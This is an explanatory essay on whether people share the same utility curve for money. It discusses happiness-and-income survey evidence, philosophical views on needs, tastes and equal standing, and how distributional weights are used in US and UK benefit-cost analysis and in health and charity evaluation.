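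MacAskill and colleagues have a better argument from gambles. Suppose Abel and Beth can each have 45 for certain, or toss a coin that gives 80 to one of them and 20 to the other. The toss has an expected value of 50 for each, so both would rationally choose it. Anyone who insists on equal results has to overrule both. A comment on the online essay *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* extends this to the monster. If its life were good enough, everybody might accept near-certain misery for a tiny chance of living it. But Ana already has her disability and never had a chance of being Ben, so she can reasonably ask why a gamble nobody offered her should determine what she gets.

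The essay proposes valuing equality as well as total utility, with each mattering less the more of it there is. On that view, a utility monster might still get a very large share, but it would always be better for the monster to share some of what it had.

### Do happier people gain more from money?

None of these arguments shows how much real people differ. Surveys might help if they let us compare how much happy and unhappy people gain from the same increase in income.

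The best-known evidence comes from *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), in which Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers worked together to settle a disagreement. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, and Killingsworth had reported in 2021 that it kept rising. The 2023 paper reanalysed Killingsworth's data. He had asked 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" through their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", which gave more than 1.7 million reports.

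The reanalysis ranked the people in each income group by their average happiness and compared the same percentiles across groups. The 15th percentile, for example, is the happiness level that 15 percent of an income group fall below. The numbers below show how steeply each percentile rose with the logarithm of household income.

| Position in the income group | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
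|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Above $100,000, the slopes for the least happy 15 percent were too small to distinguish from zero. At the 85th percentile of happiness, the slope was steeper above $100,000 than below it. Killingsworth and colleagues suggested that money can't relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression.

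All of these differences are small. Median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, and the changes in slope are small variations on that effect.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that the slope changes. The $100,000 threshold came from the older study, not the new data. The method also fitted separate lines on either side of the threshold without requiring them to meet, and at the 15th percentile happiness jumps upwards at exactly that income. When Arslan fitted a curve without fixing its shape in advance, it did not fit clearly better than a straight line. If happiness levelled off among the least happy, it did so only above $200,000, where there were few people.

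Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that unhappy people gain less from money, because nobody's income changed during the analysis. Suppose three people on a low income rate their happiness at 50, 60 and 70, and three on a high income rate theirs at 50, 65 and 80. The bottom rating is the same in both groups and the top one is 10 points higher. At least three explanations fit these numbers:

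- Extra income does nothing for the least happy person and adds 10 points for the happiest.
- Extra income rearranges people. It would take the first person from 50 to 65, the second from 60 to 80 and the third from 70 down to 50.
- Extra income makes everyone 5 points happier, for true levels of 55, 65 and 75, but richer people spread their answers one and a half times as widely around the middle. They then report 50, 65 and 80.

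Everyone gains equally only under the third explanation, which requires only that people use the scale differently. Floor and ceiling effects are a less likely cause. If the happiest people had been running out of room at the top of the scale, the slope at the 85th percentile should have flattened, but it got steeper. Calibration questions like those Benjamin and colleagues developed could test whether richer people spread their answers more widely.

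Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, draw a much stronger conclusion, reading the data as showing that the marginal utility of income is no lower at high incomes than at low ones. But the slopes measure happiness against the *logarithm* of income, so we have to divide them by income to find the effect of one dollar. At the 30th percentile, the slope is 1.33 below $100,000 and 1.21 above it, so a dollar adds about 4.4 times as much happiness at $50,000 as at $200,000. For a dollar to add the same amount at both incomes, the slope would have to be four times as steep at $200,000.

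So we still know very little about how widely people's curves differ after allowing for their needs. Leive and Sun found that lottery winnings raised life satisfaction more among healthier people. This is better evidence of unequal gains because the money came partly by chance. But the study compares two large groups, so we can learn hardly anything from it about a particular Ana and Ben.

### Grapefruit and avocados

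Suppose we could measure exactly how much each person gains. In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados between two people, Jones and Smith. In one version, both want the fruit only for a vitamin they need. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

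In another version, Jones and Smith differ in their tastes. Jones loves grapefruit and would pay up to $1 a pound for them, but detests avocados. Smith likes both and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, so a difference in income doesn't explain the prices they would pay. Well over a hundred people answered each version.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin for Jones / Smith (mg) | Chose it for needs | Chose it for tastes |
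|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 / 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 / 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 / 750 | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 / 600 | 2% | 35% |

The last division produces the largest total in both versions, but only 2 percent chose it when the fruit met a need, compared with 35 percent when it satisfied a taste. Most people in the need version gave Smith sixteen pieces and Jones eight, to make up for Smith's body getting less out of grapefruit. This is close to Sen's view of the disabled person.

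The benefits are in the same proportions in both versions, so people can't have been applying one rule to the amounts alone. The percentages may not reflect people's moral views in general, since the respondents were all applicants to one university and the case was imaginary. The respondents may also have suspected that 600 milligrams was too little to keep Smith healthy, or that what someone will pay for fruit is a poor guide to how much they enjoy it. But the gap of 54 percentage points between the two versions is too large to be due to chance.

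### Urgency, champagne and low expectations

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon had already argued in 1975 that the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how urgent their interest is, not on how strongly they want something. A man might willingly go hungry to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't mean other people have as much reason to help with the monument as to help him eat. On this view, Jones and Smith have an urgent claim to a vitamin they need and a much weaker one to a fruit they like.

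Scanlon thought we judge how urgent someone's claim is by standards that don't depend on that person's own tastes. Sen objected to relying on such standards alone. He thought we can take account of whether someone is hungry, cold or oppressed and still care about what they enjoy.

Tastes cause a different problem for anyone who wants to make people equally well off. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a rich man writing his will. One of his children is blind and another is a playboy with expensive tastes. Both may need more money than his other children to be equally satisfied with their lives. Most people would give extra to the blind child, but few would give extra to the playboy because he needs champagne to get the satisfaction the others get from beer. The man also has a child who wants to be a politician and one who sculpts in expensive materials, and their claims seem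 to fall between those of the first two.

Maximising total utility avoids the champagne problem, since money given to someone who needs champagne usually adds less utility than it would elsewhere. But the same reasoning gives less to Sen's disabled person. To help the blind child and refuse the playboy, we need to know why each of them gets less out of money, and a utility curve doesn't show the reason. John Rawls answered that people are responsible for their own aims. This seems fair to the playboy, but it is less convincing when a taste comes from an upbringing the person didn't choose.

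Utility is an even less reliable guide when people have adapted to hardship. Sen supposes that the disabled person is as happy as anyone else, because he has a cheerful disposition, expects little or thinks he is paying for the sins of a past life. He still gains less than others from an extra dollar, so maximising total utility gives him less money, and equalising utility no longer gives him more. Rawls's rule, which compares people by goods such as income and liberties, gives him nothing extra for his disability either.

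Yet many people would think he should have help to get around. Sen concluded that his claim to help must rest on what a person is able to do, such as move about, eat properly and take part in community life. He called these *basic capabilities*. He admitted that somebody has to decide how much each capability matters, and that the answer will vary between societies. Helping a contented man could also force a benefit on him that he doesn't want, but letting him refuse the help would avoid this.

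### Treating people as if they were alike

The same-curve assumption is therefore very unlikely to be exactly true. There are still three reasons to act as if it were, and they justify different things.

Lerner's reason for assuming that people have equal capacities to benefit from money is that this may be the best available estimate when we can't tell their capacities apart. Small errors in the assumption also lose little utility. Suppose Ana and Ben both have logarithmic utility, but Ben gains 1.2 times as much as Ana from a dollar at the same income. Dividing the money equally then loses as much total utility as starting from the best division and cutting both incomes by 0.4 percent. If he gains twice as much, the equivalent cut is 5.5 percent. Lerner's reason no longer applies where we have good evidence of a difference, as with an unpaid bill for insulin.

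A planner who relies on estimates alone can be swayed by extravagant claims, however. Suppose Ben says he feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ana, and the planner thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is right and a 99 percent chance that they are alike. Measured in Ana's units, Ben's expected multiplier is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11, so with logarithmic utility he should get eleven times as much money as she does. If he had claimed a million and the planner had given that the same 1 percent chance, he would get about ten thousand times as much. But if the planner measures the original claim in Ben's units, Ana's multiplier is either 1 or a thousandth, so her expected multiplier is about 0.99 and they should get almost equal shares. The answer therefore depends on whose utility supplies the unit, and the planner has no obvious reason to choose Ana's, which favours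 Ben.

The assumption therefore helps guard against self-serving claims like Edgeworth's about his own class and sex. According to one comment on *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, if we can't picture a real utility monster, we are probably reacting to something that only claims to be one in order to get more resources. Doctors can confirm a need such as Ana's, but no test could confirm that Ben feels everything more strongly, so it is reasonable to demand much better evidence for a greater capacity than for a need. Demanding evidence hurts people whose needs are real but hard to prove, such as those with chronic pain, so the standard of proof for needs shouldn't be too high.

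Neither of these reasons would hold if happiness could be measured perfectly, but the third, a principle of equal standing, might. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* traces the history of that slogan, which John Stuart Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham. Edgeworth wanted to apply it "very cautiously" until science could measure pleasure. If the slogan means that a unit of happiness counts equally whoever feels it, a utility monster can still take nearly everything. But it can also mean that each person has an equal claim to the means of living well, and then a greater capacity for pleasure gives nobody a right to more of them.

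Sen points out that the two readings agree when everybody has the same curve. When the curves differ, we have to choose one reading or find a compromise. Someone who chooses equal standing can keep dividing money as if everyone had the same curve, but can no longer defend the division by saying it produces the most utility.

People can have equal standing even if disability and illness are taken into account. Sen called Rawls's approach "partially blind" because Rawls judged people only by the goods they had and overlooked how differently they could use them. A government could follow Tesfatsion's rule of meeting needs first and dividing the rest equally. Ana would then get her insulin, and Ben would get no extra money for being easier to please.

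## Using the assumption to weigh public policies

When governments build roads, set safety standards or change taxes, they almost always help some people at the expense of others. In *benefit-cost analysis*, economists express each gain and loss in money, usually by estimating what people would pay to get the gain or avoid the loss, and add them up. A policy passes if the total is positive.

Suppose a new bus route would be worth $150 a year to Ben, who has $80,000, but would cost Ana, who has $20,000, $100 a year because her stop would close. The net benefit is $50 a year, so the plan passes. People often call this an unweighted sum. According to *Circular A-4* (2023), the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies on analysing regulations, that name is inaccurate because the sum gives every dollar the same weight, whatever the recipient's income.

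The sum measures total utility correctly only if marginal utility doesn't fall as people get richer, or if richer people get more out of everything by just enough to offset the fall. Economists who add plain dollars usually defend the sum as a measure of efficiency instead. The route meets Kaldor's condition, since Ben could compensate Ana and still gain, and a government can help poorer people through taxes and benefits. But as with the bicycle, this defence works only if somebody actually compensates Ana.

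### Turning the curve into weights

A *distributional weight* multiplies a person's gain or loss before the analyst adds it to everyone else's. With the isoelastic function, an extra dollar adds about y^(−η) to the utility of somebody with income y. Utility numbers are hard to interpret, so analysts divide by the marginal utility of a person with some reference income r, often the national median. The weight is then

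y^(−η) / r^(−η) = (r/y)^η.

If r is $40,000 and η is 1, Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is ½. The bus route adds $75 and takes away $200, so it fails. With a reference income of $20,000, the weights would be 1 and ¼, and the route would still fail, because changing r multiplies every weight by the same number. (The formula suits small changes. For a large one, as Hammitt notes, the weight should use the average marginal utility between the old income and the new one.)

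With a reference income of $75,000, roughly the American median in 2022, the weights are:

| Household income | η = 0.6 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 1.93 | 3.00 | 4.66 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Analysts can sometimes disagree on η and still reach the same verdict on a policy. Ana's weight is 4^η times Ben's, so the bus route fails whenever 4^η is above 1.5, which happens when η is above about 0.3. The averages from happiness surveys and from the large meta-analysis are far higher.

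Anyone who uses the formula has to accept the same-curve assumption, or something close to it, because the formula has no multiplier for people who get more utility from everything.

### Priority for the worse off

These weights aim only at the largest total utility. Somebody might also think that a gain matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off, even if the gain itself is no larger. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*. A prioritarian adds up g(u), where u is a person's utility and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Hammitt explains that a dollar's weight is then proportional to

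g′(u) × u′(y).

The factor u′(y) is how much the dollar helps, and g′(u) is how much a unit of help counts for someone at that level.

For example, let u be ln y and g(u) be −e^(−u), so that both factors equal 1/y. A dollar adds four times as much utility for Ana as for Ben, and each unit of her utility counts four times as much as his, so her dollar counts 16 times as much. A utilitarian who thought η was 2 would use the same weight. If an official announces a weight of 16, we can't tell whether they think a dollar adds 16 times as much utility for Ana or want to give her priority.

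Two people with the same income can have the same marginal-utility weight but different full weights if one is worse off in other ways. Suppose an illness lowers Ana's utility by 0.357 at every income, so an extra dollar still adds as much to her utility as it did before. Her marginal-utility weight is the same as that of a healthy person with her income. With the g above, her full weight is 43 percent higher because she is worse off. A prioritarian therefore needs to compare people's levels of utility as well as their gains.

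Hammitt also reports the economist Itai Sher's warning that officials who choose weights for whatever reasons seem fair to them can end up ranking policy A above B, B above C and C above A. Sher showed in 2024 that they can avoid such circular rankings only if the weights come from adding up some function of each person's utility.

### The rise and fall of the American weights

In the 2023 version of Circular A-4, OMB allowed but didn't require agencies to use income weights. Those that did had to apply the same weights to costs and benefits and also publish the traditional, unweighted sum. They couldn't use the weighted total as their main estimate if it was a less informative measure of people's welfare than the traditional one.

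OMB used the formula above, setting y to the median income of each income group, r to the US median income and η to 1.4. It justified the weights by diminishing marginal utility, which it defined by comparing the same person with fewer and with more goods. Since OMB used the weights to compare different people, its justification also needs the same-curve assumption.

The economist Kip Viscusi, who reviewed a draft for OMB, complained that nobody could replicate the choice of 1.4. OMB had considered six lines of evidence without explaining how it combined them. By his account, OMB didn't use the meta-analysis with the average of 1.61 because that study contained 75 duplicate estimates.

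OMB made an exception for risks to life. American agencies put the same value on a small reduction in the risk of death for rich and poor people, and OMB told them not to weight this value by income. It reasoned that richer people would pay more for the reduction but their dollars carry smaller weights, so the two effects cancel out.

OMB's income weights exactly cancel the differences in what people would pay to reduce a risk only if that amount rises by 1.4 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Most of the studies Viscusi reviews estimate a rise below 1 percent, and several estimate one near 0.6 percent. At 0.6 percent, OMB's formula would count a risk to a household with an income of $25,000 about 2.4 times as much as the same risk to a household with an income of $75,000. Valuing everyone's risk equally is easier to defend as a decision that lives matter equally than as a result of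 the formula.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), agencies had to follow the 2023 version of Circular A-4 for proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and for other final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing OMB's director to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025, Section 6(b)).

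OMB's list of memoranda dates the rescission to February 12. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives January, the date of the order. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then revoked OMB's 2023 guidance on federal programmes, which contained the same weights, and brought back the 1992 version from April 8.

### Whether agencies should use weights, and whether they can

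Viscusi objected that the weights didn't reflect what Americans want their government to maximise. At an η of 1.4, taking a dollar from a household on $1 million is worthwhile if three cents of it reach a household on the median income. President Biden had promised not to raise income taxes on households below $400,000, yet his OMB's formula counted a dollar at that income as less than ten cents. The promise is weak evidence of how much a dollar benefits anyone, since politicians make such promises to win votes. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis wrote to OMB to oppose the weights.

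In Viscusi's best argument, a family with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000 that a flood would destroy without a flood wall. With a weight of 4.66, saving the house counts as about $116,400, so a wall that costs median-income taxpayers $100,000 would pass a cost-benefit test. Giving the family $50,000 instead would cost half as much and leave them better off. That is a good reason not to build the wall, but the cash also does better than the wall in the weighted analysis, provided the analyst includes it among the options. The problem arises when an agency can build walls but cannot hand out money.

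For this reason, Viscusi would leave redistribution mostly to taxes and transfers, and have agencies report who gains and who loses. Cordes, who also reviewed the draft, wanted separate figures for efficiency and distribution so that politicians could weigh the two themselves. Separate figures are more transparent than a single weighted total, but politicians who read both and approve the bus route still implicitly decide how much Ana's dollar counts.

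Cordes also doubts that an extra dollar is worth less to a person as they get richer. That doubt is harder to maintain after the lottery studies and the surveys that followed people as their incomes changed. But he is right that even if each person values an extra dollar less as they get richer, a rich person need not value it less than a poorer person does.

Other critics thought that agencies would never have the data or the time. Acland (2025) disputes this in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, drawing on experience at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the first weighted analysis to appear in the government's official journal. Analysts start with a survey of households similar to those a policy would affect. They adjust each household's income for taxes, benefits and household size, calculate its weight, and average the weights in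 proportion to how much each household gains or loses. They then multiply the ordinary estimate of a cost or benefit by that average.

Weighting can turn a net gain into a net loss. For an FDA proposal on testing talc cosmetics for asbestos, the multiplier was 1.40 for consumers' benefits and 1.96 for their costs, because the costs fell more heavily on poorer households. In Acland's hypothetical example, unweighted benefits of $10 million and costs of $9 million become about $14.0 million and $17.6 million, so the consumers lose overall. For a proposed rule to protect workers from heat, weighting only raised the ratio of benefits to costs from 1.18 to 1.29, since the workers were not especially poor.

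A third example is a proposed rule to raise pay in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. It would have given teachers $1.18 billion and cost taxpayers $1.89 billion. Acland reports that weighting makes the two sums about equal. But the published multipliers, 0.713 for teachers and 0.509 for taxpayers, turn them into $0.84 billion and $0.96 billion, so the rule's costs would still exceed its benefits unless the analyst also counted benefits to the children or other staff.

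Acland keeps every weight between 0.2 and 5, so that gains and losses to the very poor don't outweigh everyone else's, and admits that these limits are arbitrary. The limits are sensible given how little anyone knows about the curve at very low incomes, but they mean that a family with almost nothing gets the same weight as one that is merely poor. Acland has shown that agencies can calculate weights for real policies, but this doesn't resolve Viscusi's main doubts, which are about the right η and whether people share a curve.

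### The Green Book and income doublings

The British government still encourages distributional weighting. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guidance on choosing between projects, counts distributional effects as part of a project's social value. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the guidance's stronger encouragement to use distributional weights where relevant. However, London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds no major new guidance on distributional analysis.

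One difficulty is working out who ends up with a benefit. If a faster train lets landlords near the station raise their rents, some of the passengers' gain goes to the landlords, and the analyst should apply the landlords' weights to that part. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026), a study of the department's own weighting method, considers such effects.

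Governments also use falling marginal utility to compare the present with the future. Cordes describes how Britain arrives at its yearly discount rate of 3.5 percent:

1.5 + 1.0 × 2.0 = 3.5.

The 1.5 reflects a preference for earlier benefits over later ones, the 1.0 is η, and the 2.0 is the expected percentage growth in income. After 35 years of such growth, incomes will have doubled, and a pound will count half as much for that reason alone. A government that discounts this way but doesn't weight today's pounds by income counts a pound for less if it goes to richer people in the future, but in full if it goes to richer people now.

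Charities that compare programmes in poor countries use a simpler rule. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, measures benefits against the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. It counts a doubling the same for everyone, as if all people shared Bernoulli's logarithmic utility curve.

*GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* (Ligon and Woolley, 2022) argues that the logarithm undercounts gains to the poorest. Doubling the consumption of somebody on $300 a year would add about 1.5 times as much utility as doubling that of somebody on $600 if η were 1.61, but only about three-quarters as much if η were 0.6.

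### Weights by judgement

In Hammitt's view, no estimate of η can settle such disputes, whether it comes from gambles, surveys, saving or tax rates. Someone may save in good years simply because they like a steady life, even if an extra dollar would help them almost as much in a good year as in a bad one. If legislators give priority to the worse off, tax rates reflect g′(u) × u′(y), the weight placed on extra utility times the utility of an extra dollar, and nobody can recover u′(y) from the rates alone.

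The economists Daniel Acland and David Greenberg treated the size of marginal utility as a technical question and priority for the worse off as a moral one. Hammitt replies that the first question isn't purely technical, because every answer depends on assumptions that observation can't confirm. He suggests that officials either judge directly how much a dollar should count at different incomes, or judge marginal utility and priority for the worse off separately and multiply the two. In his view, they should use only characteristics they can observe reasonably well, such as income and health, and not try to detect who gets more out of life.

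His argument applies equally to giving everyone a weight of one. Agencies do this when they add up plain dollars, so OMB still made a judgement when it restored the 2003 circular. Officials can limit how much depends on their judgement by trying several values of η. If a policy passes with every value from 0.6 to 2, they don't need to choose between them, and if it passes only below 1.1, they can report that limit.

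Hammitt thinks weights should differ even between people with equal incomes, and will probably be smaller for older people. Suppose two people each have $100,000 in savings and no other income. One expects to live five more years and can spend $20,000 a year, while the other expects to live twenty and can spend $5,000 a year. If utility rises with the logarithm of yearly spending, and we ignore interest, an extra dollar adds four times as much utility for the person with longer to live. Older people's weights may also be smaller because they are less likely to be supporting children.

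The savings argument is much weaker if both people have pensions that last for life. Hammitt adds that poor health probably lowers the value of money when insurance covers the medical bills, and raises it when patients have to pay. His claim about insured patients is less certain than he suggests, because the American and European studies disagree.

He also gives a reason based on priority. Under the *fair innings* principle, older people have a weaker claim to public help in staying alive because they have already had more years. A prioritarian who counts a long life as part of being well off could extend this to money and give less weight to older people's dollars, even if the dollars did them just as much good.

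### When income weights favour the wrong person

Suppose Ben is healthy and has $20,000, while Ana has $24,000 but must spend $6,000 of it on insulin and other treatment. If η is 1.61, the ratio of their weights depends on whether the analyst uses Ana's full $24,000 or the $18,000 she has left after treatment.

| Basis for the weights | Ana | Ben | Whose dollar counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $24,000 | $20,000 | Ben's, 1.34 times as much |
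| Money left after treatment | $18,000 | $20,000 | Ana's, 1.18 times as much |

Suppose a policy gives Ana $100 and costs Ben $110. It fails with income weights, because his loss counts as about $148 and her gain as $100. It passes with weights based on what is left after treatment, because her gain then counts as about $118 and his loss as $110.

Ana's dollar counts more than Ben's only if her treatment costs more than $4,000. If she paid $219 a year for insulin, as the average privately insured American does, and had no other medical costs, Ben's dollar would still count about 1.32 times as much as hers. Ben's dollar would also count more again if diabetes reduced the benefit she gets from ordinary spending by more than about 16 percent, which is within the range that Finkelstein and colleagues found for older Americans with chronic diseases.

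One remedy is to use finer weights. Acland's method already adjusts for household size, because five people need more money than one person does, and analysts could also subtract medical costs from income. This would hardly change the results for a policy that affects everyone with an income of $24,000, since few of them have medical bills like Ana's. It would matter much more for a cap on insulin prices, which benefits only people who need insulin.

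But finer weights only change how an analyst scores a policy, and Ana still has to pay her bill. The weights also fail for people in the greatest need. If Ana skips treatment because she can't afford it, her medical spending is zero, and the analyst will treat her as a healthy person with $24,000.

Insurance removes Ana's treatment bill. If three people in every hundred each need $6,000 of treatment, charging everyone $180 covers the cost. Ana then has $23,820 and Ben has $19,820. Income weights now correctly count Ben's dollar 1.34 times as much as Ana's, unless diabetes affects her in other ways. Without insurance, taxes and transfers based on income alone would move money from Ana to Ben, even though she has less left to live on.

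A government can also supply the insulin. If Ana already buys it, free insulin helps her only as much as the cash she saves. It helps most if she would otherwise skip doses to pay the rent. Few people who don't need insulin have a reason to ask for it. But Ana can't exchange it for something she needs more, and rich diabetics get it too, so the government may want to pay for it with taxes that rise with income. Officials also have to decide which other goods to supply, and they may leave out what people with unusual needs require.

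### Counting years of healthy life

A health service can compare treatments without deciding how much a dollar is worth to each person. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* describes a common unit, the *disability-adjusted life year*, equal to the loss of one year of life in perfect health. If a health service spends its budget to prevent as many of these lost years as possible, it counts a healthy year the same whether the patient is rich or poor.

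This is very different from asking what patients would pay. If the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death rises by 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, and Ana would pay $50 on an income of $20,000, then Ben would pay about $115 on an income of $80,000. An analyst who adds plain dollars would count his safety 2.3 times as much as hers. Hammitt describes one way to set weights, which is to assume that the cut does both of them equal good. Under that assumption, her dollar should count 2.3 times as much as his.

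Counting everyone's healthy years equally applies the same-curve assumption to health, where it may be no more accurate than it is for money. Some people surely enjoy their healthy years more than others do. But few of us would want a hospital to investigate which patients enjoy life most, so the case for counting those years equally depends more on people's equal standing than on measuring their utility.

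The rule doesn't treat all patients equally, though. Suppose an operation would give Ana and Ben ten more years each, but Ana has diabetes, and the health service counts a year with diabetes as 0.9 of a healthy one. The operation then scores 9 for Ana and 10 for Ben, so if only one of them can have it, Ben gets it. Like the disabled person in Sen's example, Ana is worse off to begin with and then receives less.

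Many people don't want to maximise the years of life gained. Hammitt describes a survey in which Matthew Adler and colleagues asked 2,000 French residents which of two patients should get a treatment. The answers of 65 percent fitted a consistent rule. Of this group, only 13 percent would treat whoever gained more years, while 40 percent followed the fair innings principle and 30 percent would treat the patients equally.

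A health service also needs to know how much to spend in total, and counting healthy years isn't enough to decide whether the next $100,000 should buy insulin or improve a bus route. That decision requires an exchange rate between health and money. GiveWell counts preventing one death as roughly equal to doubling a hundred people's consumption for a year. It based this partly on a 2019 survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who put more value on preventing deaths, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff had.
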